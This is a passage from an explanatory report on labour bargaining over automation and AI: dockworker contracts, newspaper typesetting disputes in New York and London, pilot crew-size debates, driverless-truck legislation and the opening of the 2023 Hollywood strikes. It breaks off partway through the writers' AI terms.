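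In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the Board had defined the work wrongly. The Court said the Board should have started with the work longshoremen did before containers and asked how the rules tried to preserve it. The Board had looked only at what consolidators and truckers did after containers arrived, and under that definition longshoremen could never bargain for any share of container packing. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether the rules were lawful.

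The Board then approved the rules except as applied to certain truckers and warehouses that had always handled cargo near the port. It reasoned that containers had eliminated the longshoremen's part of that handling, so there was nothing left to preserve. In 1985 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this distinction and upheld the rules in full. Unions make such agreements because new technology has made their members' work unnecessary. The effect on other workers, however severe, was irrelevant as long as the union's purpose was to protect its own members' jobs. By the same logic, a union and an employer could probably agree that employees will keep doing a task that AI has made redundant.

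The Federal Maritime Commission, which regulates shipping lines, considered whether the rules were unfair to the lines' customers. Shipping lines may not discriminate unreasonably among customers, and the rules made the lines treat a manufacturer that packed its own containers better than a small firm that relied on a consolidator. An administrative judge weighed the harm to customers against the benefit to dockworkers. The judge found too little evidence of measurable financial harm and ruled for the union.

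The Commission overruled that decision in 1987 and found the practices unreasonable and discriminatory. It refused to weigh labor interests at all in deciding whether the practices were lawful. According to the Department of Justice's *International Longshoremen's Association, et al., Petitioners v. Federal Maritime Commission, et al* (1988), the Commission ordered the lines to stop but gave them 90 days to adjust their labor contracts.

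The D.C. Circuit upheld the Commission in August 1988. The judges reasoned that labor law requires employers to bargain over preserving work but does not guarantee that workers will keep it. They also reasoned that a union contract cannot authorize conduct that another law forbids. A clause on AI that survives a challenge under labor law may therefore still fail if it makes the employer break its legal duties to customers.

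Earlier court orders kept the union and the shipping lines from enforcing the rules consistently until 1983, about four years before the Commission ruled against them. The current contract reproduces parts of the rules but omits the parts that reserved the 50-mile work for dockworkers. In another clause, the two sides acknowledge that any chance of winning the work back depends on matching local pay and having no "restrictive rules." Employers now pay 25 cents a ton into a fund that helps subsidize packing stations that use ILA labor.

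The negotiators protected the royalty better than the work, because if employers could no longer pay it in its existing form, they had to raise an equivalent amount another way.

### The strike of October 2024

ILA members went on strike again from October 1 to October 3, 2024. Fortune (2025) reports 45,000 strikers, while FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports* reports that the resulting contract covers 24,000 container workers. FreightWaves puts the cost to the US economy at up to $2 billion. Unlike Nixon in the 1971 West Coast strike, President Joe Biden declined to intervene and sent negotiators instead.

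The strikers returned to work after employers agreed to raise the top hourly wage by about 62 percent over six years, from $39 to $63. The raise depended on the two sides also agreeing on automation by January 15, 2025, so the union could still threaten a second strike.

Talks broke down in November over employers' demand for more semi-automated rail-mounted gantry cranes, which stack containers in the terminal yard. Dennis Daggett, the union's executive vice president, argued in an essay quoted by Recycling Today that these cranes already did 95 percent of their work automatically. In December President-elect Donald Trump met Daggett and his father Harold, the union's president, and then publicly backed them. The union and employers reached a deal on January 8. Nearly 99 percent of the members who voted approved it in February, and the contract runs until September 30, 2030.

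### Limits on machines and AI

The two sides described the new contract very differently. The International Longshoremen's Association (2025) announced "full protections against automation," while USMX told its members that the deal created a framework for introducing technology to modernize the ports. The text supports the employers' description better, although it contains several firm bans:

- Employers may not build fully automated terminals or use fully automated equipment to handle containers. The contract defines "fully automated" as "devoid of human interaction," so the ban does not cover a machine with a remote operator.
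- They may not use remotely operated cranes to load or unload ships.
- They may add remotely operated yard cranes, but a dockworker must be able to control the movement of the cargo. Each crane needs its own operator whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. Rail-mounted cranes already in use can continue as before.
- They may not use automation, artificial intelligence or quantum computing to perform clerical functions. Clerks must also visually check every container that enters or leaves by truck, in real time and not from a recording.

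The AI clause is much stronger than the West Coast promise to discuss the technology. It protects clerks' jobs but does not require employers to test whether an AI system is safe or accurate. It may also be hard to apply, because clerks already use computer systems with some automated features. Melissa Atkins, a labor lawyer quoted by Supply Chain Dive, expected conflict over AI and automation to continue after the contract took effect.

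The employer must notify the union before buying any technology that the contract does not ban. The local union and the employer then have 120 days to negotiate. If they fail to agree, a committee with three members from each side has 30 days to resolve the dispute. If the committee also fails, the dispute goes to an arbitrator within another 30 days. The arbitrator must rule within 30 days of the end of the hearing.

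The union can therefore delay a new system by about seven months, plus the length of the hearing, compared with about nine days on the West Coast. But the arbitrator's ruling binds both sides, so the union cannot block the system indefinitely. Employers can begin a demonstration of up to about 30 days while negotiations continue. A minor change that does not reduce staffing or hours can skip the procedure if both chairs of the committee agree.

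The union can ask an outside auditor to check whether a system works as the employer described it. An employer that has broken the technology rules owes $10,000 a day to the local container royalty fund. If the employer refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labor despite the contract's no-strike clause.

Wiseman (2025) reported in *U.S. dockworkers approve a 6-year contract that will avoid a strike* that ports would get more leeway to modernize but would have to hire new workers when they did. The contract's technology article contains no such general requirement. Employers must propose staffing levels and identify any new work, but the standard notification letter lets them answer that a system will create no new work. The firmest staffing rule requires one operator for each new yard crane, which limits how many jobs the crane can replace but does not guarantee that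 total employment will grow.

### What the terms cost

Port operators argue that American ports are falling behind more automated ones in Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore. That comparison cannot show how much of the gap is due to union rules, because the ports also differ in layout, cargo and working hours. The rival studies of Los Angeles and Long Beach suggest that automation saves labor but may not move cargo any faster. If the same is true on the East Coast, limits on automation probably affect employers' wage bills more than the speed of cargo handling.

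Operators also complained about attendance. According to The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6-Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology* (2025), Harold Daggett told members that no-shows had to stop because reliability was critical to their case against automation. The contract requires every port to adopt an absenteeism policy.

As a hypothetical example of what the crane rule might cost, suppose a terminal has 20 new yard cranes and one person could safely supervise five. The terminal would need four operators without the rule and 20 with it. At $54 an hour, the top wage since October 2026, the 16 extra operators would cost $6,912 for an eight-hour shift. If the terminal handled 1,500 containers in that shift, the rule would add about $4.60 per container, far less than the $56 levy on a container with ten tons of cargo.

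The union has accepted that the levy can drive business away. When the total was $5.10 a ton, the ILA and USMX agreed that it put shipping lines that used ILA labor at a disadvantage on some routes. Starting in January 2015, they cut it to 55 cents a ton for Caribbean cargo at Florida and Gulf ports, and the current contract keeps that discount.

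## Newspaper printers: lifetime job guarantees in New York, defeat in London

In 1974, New York's newspaper printers let two publishers fully automate typesetting in exchange for lifetime job guarantees. The new machines would end the printers' trade, whereas those the dockworkers had bargained over still left some longshore work. In 1986, News International moved its London newspapers to a new plant and dismissed its printers without any such bargain.

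### Typesetting and the daily deadline

For most of the twentieth century, newspapers set type on Linotype machines. An operator retyped a reporter's story at a keyboard, and the machine cast each line from molten metal. Other printers arranged the lines into pages, which the paper used to make plates for its presses. The New York Times had 160 Linotypes, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*.

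Two inventions threatened this work. The teletypesetter ran a Linotype from punched paper tape, so a news agency could supply stock tables that local printers didn't have to type. Phototypesetting, or "cold type," replaced the molten metal with photographic images of the text. Once computers controlled the process, a newspaper could typeset a story from the reporter's own typing, without anyone retyping it.

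Until then, printers had unusual power because a newspaper can never make up a missed edition, whereas a port can catch up on some of its cargo after a strike. New York's printers also controlled the composing room, where they set the type. According to *Working-Class New York* (Freeman, 2021), even the foremen belonged to Local 6 of the International Typographical Union, known as "Big Six," and the local had a virtual veto over automation. Printers could also insist on resetting advertisements that arrived already set, which cost the publishers $1.2 million a year, according to Vanity Fair's *The Long Goodbye* (2012).

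### The strike of 1962–63

In 1962 the publishers wanted to set their financial tables from news agency tape. Bertram Powers, the new president of Big Six, wanted higher pay, a 35-hour week and a common expiration date for all the newspaper unions' contracts. The Newspaper Guild, which represented reporters and office staff, settled its contracts about five weeks before the printers did, which set the pattern for the other unions. According to a Daily News chronology, the printers asked for 48 contract changes, which the publishers priced at $98.04 per man per week. The printers voted 2,003 to 47 to strike.

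The printers walked out on December 8, 1962, at the four papers that Powers thought were financially sound. Within hours, other publishers locked out their staff in solidarity with the struck papers. Both sides could afford to wait. All the papers except the Daily News had strike insurance, Freeman writes, and typographers across the country agreed to give up 3 percent of their earnings to support the strikers. The publishers' alliance broke first when the New York Post reopened on March 4. The other papers resumed publishing 114 days after the walkout.

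Before the strike, the publishers had offered a raise of $9.20 a week, and the printers ended up with $12.63. They also got the common expiration date and a slightly shorter week. The publishers could now use the tape, but they could not lay anyone off because of it and had to share the savings with the union.

The union continued to make automation expensive. TIME's *Newsmen v. Printers* reports that when the New York Post tried to install a typesetting computer, Big Six demanded half of the savings in wages, and the Post gave up the machine. By 1965 the printers had won a formal veto over automation machinery, according to TIME. The Newspaper Guild struck the New York Times for 25 days that year to get the same veto but failed.

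The printers were protecting their own jobs and pay, and doing so also hurt the public. Two out-of-work reporters studied the effects for the Columbia Journalism Review. According to Vanity Fair's summary of their findings, city officials had trouble publicizing a campaign against venereal disease, and slumlords who were fined no longer had to fear a newspaper story as well.

Four of the city's seven main dailies closed within about four years of the strike. According to TIME's *Settlement in New York*, the strike hastened the Mirror's closure. When the Herald Tribune resumed publishing, it sold 92,000 fewer copies a day and its annual payroll was $1.26 million higher. It merged with two other papers in 1966, and the combined paper closed in May 1967. Some of these papers would probably have failed anyway, since several were already weak and television was taking their advertising. Powers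 had predicted in the early 1960s that only three would be left by 1970. But the strike and the new contract made it harder for the weak papers to survive, and printers lost their jobs with each closure.

### The 1974 agreement

By the early 1970s the new machines were much better. In September 1973 Powers disguised himself as an apprentice and visited a trade show, where a salesman told him the latest equipment could make union printers irrelevant. The following spring, printers at the Daily News began a slowdown. Managers produced the paper without them and locked them out for 18 days.

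The union had lost its main weapon at the Daily News but still had some leverage. The New York Times did not set its last Linotype issue until July 2, 1978, so in 1974 its printers could probably still have shut it down. On July 28 the union approved a contract with both papers, by 1,009 votes to 41 according to TIME's *New York Goes Modern*. It had these main terms:

- The contract ran for 11 years, but the job guarantee was for life. It covered 1,785 regular employees and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the Times.
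- The publishers could introduce any technology they liked. They could also drop old work rules and ignore seniority when they assigned or retrained people.
- They could reduce the workforce only by attrition, meaning that they did not replace printers who left. Anyone who agreed to retire got a $2,500 bonus, and every printer got six months' paid leave.
- Anyone who bought the Daily News had to take over the guarantee.

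The Times commented in an editorial that the contract signaled "a slow slide into oblivion by the printers' union" (quoted by McKenna, 1992, in *New York Typographical Union No. 6 v. Maxwell Newspapers, Inc.*). The union had agreed to let its membership die out. As printers retired, the papers would have no reason to hire younger ones.

### Whether the publishers kept their promise

The Times appears to have honored the guarantee. It reduced its staff by paying people to leave. Newspapers had begun offering such buyouts in the 1970s, partly to get production workers to give up lifetime guarantees, according to the American Journalism Review. In 1989 the company set aside $30 million for voluntary cuts among its unionized staff (Los Angeles Times, *New York Times to Take 4th-Quarter Charge*, 1989), though some of that money may have gone to people in other trades. In 2012, one printer covered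 by the 1974 guarantee was still on the payroll. The company's 2011 annual report to the SEC lists a typographers' contract that ran until March 2016.

The guarantee lasted 18 years at the Daily News. The paper filed for bankruptcy in December 1991, after its owner, Robert Maxwell, died and his business empire collapsed. It still employed 167 printers with lifetime jobs, whose average age was 58½. The union admitted that 108 people could do the work, and management put the number at 95. All three prospective buyers refused to take on the guarantee, as the bankruptcy judge, Tina Brozman (1992), explains in *In Re Maxwell Newspapers, Inc*.

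Brozman called the guarantees "a crippling financial burden." The printers cost $9.3 million a year, but that figure overstates the burden because the paper still needed many of them. Management counted 72 surplus printers and the union counted 59. An accountant hired by the union put the cost of each at $61,725 a year. At that rate, the surplus printers would have cost between about $3.6 million and $4.4 million a year. The paper expected to lose $7.2 million in 1992, and cutting these printers would have eliminated between half and two-thirds of that loss.

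The chief negotiator for the likely buyer, the publisher Mortimer Zuckerman, testified that an investment of about $1.5 million in equipment could eliminate the need for every typographer at the paper. The typographers cost $9.3 million a year, so the equipment would have paid for itself in about two months.

American law lets a bankrupt company cancel a union contract only if the company has first proposed changes that are necessary for its reorganization and fair to everyone, the union has refused them without good cause, and the balance of fairness clearly favors cancellation. The printers soon accepted that the lifetime guarantee would end, and the two sides argued over how quickly and for how much money.

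| | Union's last offer | Zuckerman's final offer |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 100 jobs | 80 jobs |
| When a new printing plant opened | 70 jobs | 60 jobs |
| After further cuts | 40 jobs | 15 jobs |
| Early retirement | Six years added to age and to length of service, plus $10,000 | No incentive |

Zuckerman had earlier offered to add five years to each printer's age and length of service, but withdrew the offer the night before the court hearing. Brozman let the paper cancel the contract anyway. On appeal, McKenna ruled that the last-minute change gave the printers good cause to refuse.

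Less than three weeks later, the Second Circuit's *In Re Maxwell Newspapers, Inc* (1992) reversed that ruling. The judges noted that the printers' workforce had shrunk by only 13 percent in two years, compared with 21 to 58 percent for other groups at the paper. They feared that all 1,850 of the paper's other employees would lose their jobs if the sale failed. The union had asked what a lifetime guarantee meant if nobody honored it, and the court answered that perhaps "nothing is forever today." The court did require Zuckerman to keep his offers open, including the early retirement terms, which he had restored by then. The whole package was worth about $30 million.

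The law had protected such guarantees better when the employer was not bankrupt. About a decade earlier, an appeals court opinion by Judge Merritt gave full effect to a lifetime job guarantee at another newspaper, which had dismissed its printers after a partial reorganization and merger.

Even at the Daily News, the guarantee was worth a lot. A printer who was 58½ in 1992 had been about 40 when the union signed the contract. If that printer planned to retire at 65, the guarantee covered roughly three-quarters of the years between the signing and retirement, at the highest hourly wage of any group at the paper.

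The job guarantee did nothing for younger workers who might have entered the trade. Freeman writes that composing rooms became "ghost towns" within a few years and that the International Typographical Union survived only by merging with the much larger Communications Workers of America. Its New York branch kept a separate identity within that union and is listed as Local 14156 in an NLRB case against the Times. Other newspaper workers also lost leverage, because managers with automated composing rooms could put out a paper during a strike. When most of the Daily News unions stopped work in October 1990, only the printers were not involved, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990).

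### Wapping

News International, Rupert Murdoch's British newspaper company, published the Times of London, the Sunday Times, the Sun and the News of the World. Its printers had much the same control over typesetting as New York's. They belonged to the National Graphical Association (NGA), while a second union, SOGAT, represented many of the other production and distribution workers.

The company built a plant at Wapping, in east London, and told the unions that it would print a new evening paper there. During 1985 it secretly installed a computer typesetting system and recruited a separate workforce to run the plant, with help from officials of the electricians' union.

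In talks about the existing papers, News International demanded a ban on strikes, an end to compulsory union membership and full discretion for managers. The print unions wanted security for their members' jobs. The talks failed, and the unions called a strike on January 24, 1986. The company dismissed about 5,500 strikers and printed its Sunday papers at Wapping that weekend.

British law at the time let an employer dismiss strikers without facing unfair dismissal claims, as long as it dismissed everyone on strike. News International's lawyers had advised it in December that this would be the cheapest way to shed the workforce. A strike would normally have lost a newspaper its sales, but this one saved the company the redundancy payments it would otherwise have owed.

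The printers could have stopped the papers only with help from other workers, and they got little. Electricians ran the new plant. Most of the journalists moved to Wapping against their union's instructions. The company had also hired a trucking firm, TNT, to deliver papers that used to go by train, so railway workers could not hold them up.

The strike laws of the early 1980s made it harder still to get that help. SOGAT told its members at newspaper wholesalers not to handle News International's titles. Since the wholesalers were separate employers, this was unlawful secondary action. After the union ignored an order to stop, a court seized its assets in February 1986. The law also protected pickets only at their own workplace, and the dismissed printers had never worked at Wapping. Thousands of people demonstrated there anyway, often clashing with police, but trucks kept leaving with the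 newspapers. SOGAT gave up in February 1987 under the threat of further legal action, and the NGA soon followed. Many of the dismissed workers received some compensation, but the unions did not win back their members' jobs or gain recognition at the new plant.

London's printers fared much worse than New York's partly because News International had a complete second workforce and a way to deliver its papers, so it no longer needed anything from the unions. The new machines alone do not explain the difference, since the Daily News could also print without its printers in 1974 and still gave them jobs for life.

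The Daily News tried to publish through a strike in 1990 with replacement workers. But its delivery drivers had started the strike, and circulation fell by 70 percent. The paper lost $800,000 a day for five months, and its owner, the Tribune Company, paid Robert Maxwell about $60 million to take it over.

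## Pilots and truck drivers: keeping a human at the controls

Dockworkers and printers bargained openly for jobs and pay. Airline pilots and truck drivers have jobs at stake too, but they argue mainly that automation will endanger the public. Researchers can check some of those arguments against accident records and simulator experiments. In 1981 American pilots failed to show that new airliners needed a third crew member. In 2025 researchers working for Europe's aviation regulator agreed with pilots that nobody could yet show that one pilot alone at the controls is as safe as two.

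### The third crew member

Large airliners once carried a flight engineer, who looked after the engines and fuel while two pilots flew. The *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) traces the American dispute over this job back to the 1940s. From 1948, US rules required an engineer on any airliner with a certified takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds. In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight limit with an assessment of the crew's workload. It approved the DC-9 jet for a two-person crew that year and the Boeing 737 in 1967.

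The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main American pilots' union, kept a third person on some 737s anyway. In 1970 federal arbitrators ordered three-person crews on United's 737s for the length of the next union contract, and three other airlines followed. A year later an arbitrator let Aloha Airlines use two-person crews because it flew in fair weather and light traffic. Frontier's pilots gave up the third seat in 1976. Wien's pilots went on strike in 1977 when their airline cut the third seat, and the 1979 settlement left the cut in place. United still had three people in its 737 cockpits that year.

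Jobs were part of the dispute. In the early 1960s, pilots and flight engineers had fought over which of them should occupy the third cockpit seat, which mattered much more to their unions than to passengers.

In August 1980 the FAA approved the new DC-9-80 for a crew of two. ALPA objected, and The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reports that an agreement with the union averted a walkout on March 2, 1981. Three days later President Ronald Reagan appointed a task force to review the decision. The pilots' threat had won them an independent inquiry, though not a third crew member. John McLucas, a former head of the FAA, led the task force with a NASA test pilot and an Air Force general, and they had 120 days to complete the review.

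ALPA argued that two people could become overloaded in bad weather or crowded airspace, and that a third would help them avoid other aircraft and could take over some work if a pilot fell ill. Manufacturers and airlines replied that automation had removed most of the engineer's work, and that a bored third person might distract the other two.

The task force's staff examined 230 accidents on scheduled US passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. Investigators had named the crew as a cause or factor in 74 of them.

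| Accidents, 1971–1980 | Crews of two | Crews of three |
|---|---|---|
| All, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Crews of two look safer in the first three rows and more dangerous in the last because three-person crews flew longer routes. Judging by the figures, flights averaged about 1.8 hours with three-person crews and about 55 minutes with crews of two, so an hour of flying with two people included about twice as many takeoffs and landings, when most accidents happen. McLucas and colleagues therefore preferred to count by departure, and they concluded that the two records were indistinguishable. The only statistically significant gap was in the first row, and it came mostly from passengers and crew hurt by turbulence on Boeing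 747s.

Some of the evidence favored the union. In confidential reports that pilots and controllers filed voluntarily, crews of two probably strayed from their assigned altitude more often than crews of three. When a three-person crew reported a near collision that it had seen in time to avoid, the third member had spotted the other aircraft first in 37 percent of cases. Crews of three reported 25 near collisions per million departures, compared with 15 for crews of two. Boeing had cited a similar gap as evidence for two-person crews, but it could equally mean that three people notice more. The task force declined to base a conclusion on voluntary reports.

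Its members unanimously found the DC-9-80 safe with a crew of two, and said that a third member would not be justified on safety grounds. They expected the same of the Boeing 757 and 767, then in development. But they took many of the pilots' complaints seriously, and urged the FAA to speed up collision-avoidance systems, add working airline pilots to the teams that approve new aircraft, and shield crews from calls and conversations unrelated to flying. They wrote that ALPA had "performed a public service" by raising such problems over the years.

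Airlines flew the new jets with two pilots, and the union's fears did not come true. ALPA's own *Aviation's Safeguard* describes recent decades as the safest period in commercial passenger aviation and calls two well-rested pilots an airliner's most important safety feature. Airlines became much safer without a third person in the cockpit, but engines, training and collision warnings also improved over those years, so the record can't prove that a third person would never have prevented an accident.

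### Leaving one pilot alone during the cruise

Airlines carry at least one extra pilot on many long flights so the crew can take turns resting. In 2022 a body representing the world's planemakers asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, for a plan to allow one pilot at the controls in quieter parts of a flight. Fortune (2022) reported that Airbus was studying whether two pilots could replace crews of three on long-haul routes, with one flying alone during the cruise while the other slept.

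The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) rejected pressure to introduce airliners with a single pilot on board by 2030, according to AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase*, but it was willing to consider the more limited idea of having one pilot on duty during cruise. Its December 2023 terms of reference, *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)*, called for rules that would allow such flights, provided they were at least as safe as flights with two pilots on duty.

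EASA had already commissioned research on whether they could be. A team led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre reviewed the literature, surveyed pilots across Europe, interviewed manufacturers, and put crews through experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated." They had several reasons:

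- **Illness.** In an older experiment in which a pilot simulated subtle incapacitation, the other pilot noticed after 90 seconds on average. Cameras, eye trackers and heart monitors could not yet match a colleague, who sees sweating or odd decisions and can ask what is wrong.
- **Waking up.** People can think poorly for up to 35 minutes after sleep. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a pilot has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, and a sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand the alarm and put on a mask in that time.
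- **Fatigue.** Pilots may already nap at the controls for up to 45 minutes while a colleague flies. The proposed solo periods would last 120 to 150 minutes. Four out of five crews in one simulator experiment reported high fatigue during them, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.
- **Mistakes.** A pilot flying alone has nobody to check decisions. In one simulated emergency the solo pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected the error only after the second pilot came back.
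- **Toilet breaks.** Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between visits, about as long as a solo period. A pilot who could not wait would have to leave the controls to someone who had just woken up.

These findings fall well short of proving that the idea is dangerous. One experiment had few participants and found no measurable effect of recent sleep on how crews performed after an interrupted rest. The researchers also could not judge how well the planned systems would work, because manufacturers had not given them the details. But the manufacturers wanted the rule changed and could have supplied the evidence if they had it.

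The researchers did not expect much economic gain either. Assuming that Europe would keep its existing limits on pilots' working hours, they found new costs for training and equipment but no clear savings.

EASA accepted the result for aircraft with current cockpits and described it as "aligned with expectations." It will now concentrate on new cockpit technology for flights with two pilots on duty, including software that reduces workload and sensors that monitor alertness. If that equipment works well in normal service, the agency may look at solo flying again. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) Volume II 2025 edition* (2024) schedules a public consultation for 2027 and a decision for 2030. Goytia (2025) notes in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* that the decision was originally due in 2027.

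### How much the pilots' campaign changed

Pilot unions claim much of the credit for holding off the move to smaller flight crews. In June 2023, ALPA, the European Cockpit Association and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) launched a joint campaign called "Safety Starts with 2." ALPA's president, Jason Ambrosi, recalled in late 2025 that people had talked about flying the Airbus A350 with fewer pilots as early as 2026. He credited "sustained advocacy" with stalling the idea, according to Francis (2025) in *RCO Update*.

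The dates only partly support this. EASA's research began in late 2022, before the joint campaign, and the agency insisted on equal safety from the start. A regulator applying that standard to the results on sleep, illness and cross-checking would probably have refused permission even without a campaign. But in a plan dated November 2024, about seven months before the final report, EASA refocused the task on "smart cockpits" and moved the decision to 2030. The researchers had already shared interim results, so the delay could reflect those, the agency's own doubts about the technology, political pressure, or some of each.

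The unions had a direct role in the research. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) lists the European and international pilots' federations among the members of a consultation group that commented on the work. Airbus, Dassault, Embraer and the airlines' association also belonged to the group. Union attention had a clearer effect on publicity. As criticism grew, the project dropped its plans for a LinkedIn account, stayed away from public conferences and turned its final public event into a restricted online meeting with 28 participants. The unions evidently made officials nervous, but none of this shows that they altered the findings.

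Their influence is easier to see in the United States. Francis reports that ALPA sent 175 pilots to meet members of Congress, and that 190 representatives and 35 senators signed letters asking the Department of Transportation to defend the two-pilot standard at ICAO. The union also says it secured budget language opposing federal spending on reduced crews at scheduled airlines. A technical study would not have produced those letters, which make it harder for a future administration to change position quietly.

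Ambrosi also credits the pilots with the fact that no supporter of reduced crews submitted a proposal at ICAO's 2025 assembly. Another possible explanation is the European study, which had come out a few months earlier and left supporters without the safety case they needed. IFALPA quoted the study's conclusion against them in its paper for the assembly.

### Trucks without drivers

Truck drivers have had less success than pilots and less evidence to support their case. The Teamsters, the largest American union of truck drivers, could not rely on contracts to stop driverless trucks, because most of the companies developing them do not employ its members. The union went to state legislatures instead.

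In 2023 California's legislature passed Assembly Bill 316 by large majorities. The bill would have required a trained human on board any self-driving vehicle weighing more than 10,000 pounds. At the time the state did not let companies test such heavy vehicles on public roads, so the bill would have restricted what regulators could allow later. After at least five years of testing, the Department of Motor Vehicles would have reported on the effects on public safety and employment, and lawmakers could then have considered letting the trucks run without a human on board.

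Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, writing that it was unnecessary because the department already had the authority to regulate the trucks. He also asked the state's labor agency to look for ways to reduce the effect on jobs. In 2024 he vetoed a similar measure, Assembly Bill 2286, again citing the regulators' existing powers. Newsom and the Teamsters disagreed over who should decide about driverless trucks, and how soon, and neither veto depended on a finding that the trucks were safe.

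In April 2025 the department proposed rules that would allow companies to test heavy trucks with a driver, then without one, and then put them into service. The Teamsters backed another California bill, Assembly Bill 33, aimed at driverless deliveries to homes and businesses. In Congress, Representative Vince Fong introduced a bill in July 2025 that would let driverless trucks cross state lines with nobody on board.

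Companies have run driverless trucks in Texas without waiting for California. Aurora Innovation began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, under Texas law. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat because the truck's manufacturer, Paccar, had asked for one. The observer was not there to drive, and Aurora maintained that its system did not need one. Paccar, a business partner, had obtained in Texas, at least for a time, something close to what the Teamsters had failed to get by law in California. Another company, Kodiak, has run trucks with no one in the cab on private roads in the oil fields of West Texas.

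Crash data cannot yet settle the argument. Since 2021 the federal road safety agency has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, but nobody can calculate a crash rate unless the companies also disclose how far the vehicles drove. By October 2025 Aurora had reported about 100,000 driverless miles, with no collisions that it attributed to its system.

That distance is far too short to measure the risk of deaths. American trucks are involved in roughly one fatal crash for every 50 million miles. At that rate, a human-driven fleet would average 0.002 fatal crashes over 100,000 miles, so almost any fleet would cover that distance without one. To be 95 percent confident that its trucks were no worse than average, a company would need about 150 million miles without a fatal crash. Minor collisions are more common and can reveal problems sooner, if researchers compare similar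 roads and weather.

Drivers also do work that crash rates for moving trucks may not capture. When a truck breaks down on a highway, federal rules give the driver ten minutes to set out warning triangles. Aurora asked to use flashing lights on the cab instead. Regulators refused in December 2024, then granted a temporary waiver in October 2025.

### When a safety claim also protects a job

Skeptics can fairly object that a union has good reason to present a demand for jobs as a demand for safety. A rule that requires a human at the controls also guarantees someone a wage, and passengers and legislators care more about crashes than about pilots' jobs. McLucas and colleagues doubted that this explained the pilots' position in 1981. They reasoned that pilots would not want to burden their airlines with needless costs, because they would lose their jobs if the airlines failed. That argument is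 weak when a rule applies to every airline, because all of them can pass the cost on to passengers and none loses business to a rival with smaller crews.

The same objection applies to companies, which save money if a regulator decides that a person is unnecessary. Each side's financial interest is a reason to check its claims, but it does not make them false.

Unions reply that operators notice hazards that managers miss, and both aviation inquiries support this. In the European survey, many pilots described falling asleep in the cockpit or seeing a colleague do so, which few would volunteer to an employer. In the simulator, the proposed procedure required a pilot who had just woken up to stay out of decisions until fully alert. Most participants found this hard to follow, and several called a fixed waiting period unrealistic. A captain who wakes up to an emergency is unlikely to wait before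 getting involved. Nurses similarly argue that they can see a patient getting worse before the software detects it.

Operators are less reliable judges of how much a hazard matters and what to do about it. The 1981 task force found that pilots used to three-person crews tended to doubt that two-person crews were safe, while pilots used to two-person crews tended to think them just as safe. ALPA had identified real problems with distraction and crowded airspace, but there were better remedies than a third crew member.

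One way to tell the two motives apart is to ask whether a union would accept a different remedy for the same danger. In 1981 ALPA conceded that a third crew member might one day be unnecessary if conditions improved. Today it promises to oppose reduced crews "in all forms, in all venues," according to Francis, which leaves little room for it to accept them even if the technology improves. Airbus has presented solo cruising as a way to reduce fatigue in countries with weak rest rules, but ALPA proposes that those countries tighten the rules instead. The Teamsters' 2023 bill was more open to revision than ALPA's current position, although it required a study of employment, which shows that the union wanted to protect jobs as well as other road users.

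Another reason to believe pilots is that they would face the same danger as their passengers on a flight with a reduced crew. West Coast dockworkers, by comparison, may stop work over a danger to themselves. A driverless truck has no union member on board. If it crashes, the people at risk are mostly in other vehicles, and they take no part in contract negotiations.

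## Hollywood writers and actors: rules on AI won by strikes

In 2023, American film and television writers and actors each struck for months, partly to get limits on AI into their contracts. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents about 11,500 screenwriters, and SAG-AFTRA represents about 160,000 actors and other performers. Both bargain with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which negotiates for the big studios and streaming services. The writers struck over AI before it could produce a script worth filming, unlike New York's printers, who traded their consent for concessions when machines could already do their work.

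### Two strikes in 2023

The writers walked out on May 2 and reached a tentative deal on September 24, according to Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*. The law firm DLA Piper (2023) notes that they could return to work on September 27, 148 days after the strike began. The actors joined them in July, and their strike lasted 118 days, according to Project Casting's *SAG-AFTRA Deal Summary*.

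According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the writers demanded that AI not write or rewrite scripts, that studios not use its output as source material, and that nobody train AI on work covered by the contract. The studios first offered annual meetings to discuss technology. They have long been reluctant to write rules for a technology before they have used it, and TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* gives this as a cause of the 2023 deadlock.

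Actors worried most about digital replicas, computer-made copies of a performer's face, body or voice. SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator said the studios wanted to scan background actors, pay them for one day and keep using the scans indefinitely. The studios denied this and said their proposal limited the use of a scan to the film they had hired the actor for.

Studios had few ways to replace the strikers. Almost every experienced screenwriter belonged to the WGA, which bars non-members who write for a struck company from joining later, and studios needed the same actors to finish films already in production. But the strikes put pressure on employers much more slowly than a strike at a port or a newspaper does, because studios had finished shows in reserve and saved money while production was shut down. Warner Bros. Discovery reported that the writers' strike improved its cash flow by roughly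 $100 million in the second quarter. By September it expected the two strikes to cut its 2023 earnings by $300 million to $500 million.

### What the writers got

The AI rules are in Article 72 of the Writers Guild of America's *Memorandum of Agreement for the 2023 WGA Theatrical and Television Basic Agreement* (2023). It covers generative AI, meaning software that learns patterns from data and produces content. The main terms are:

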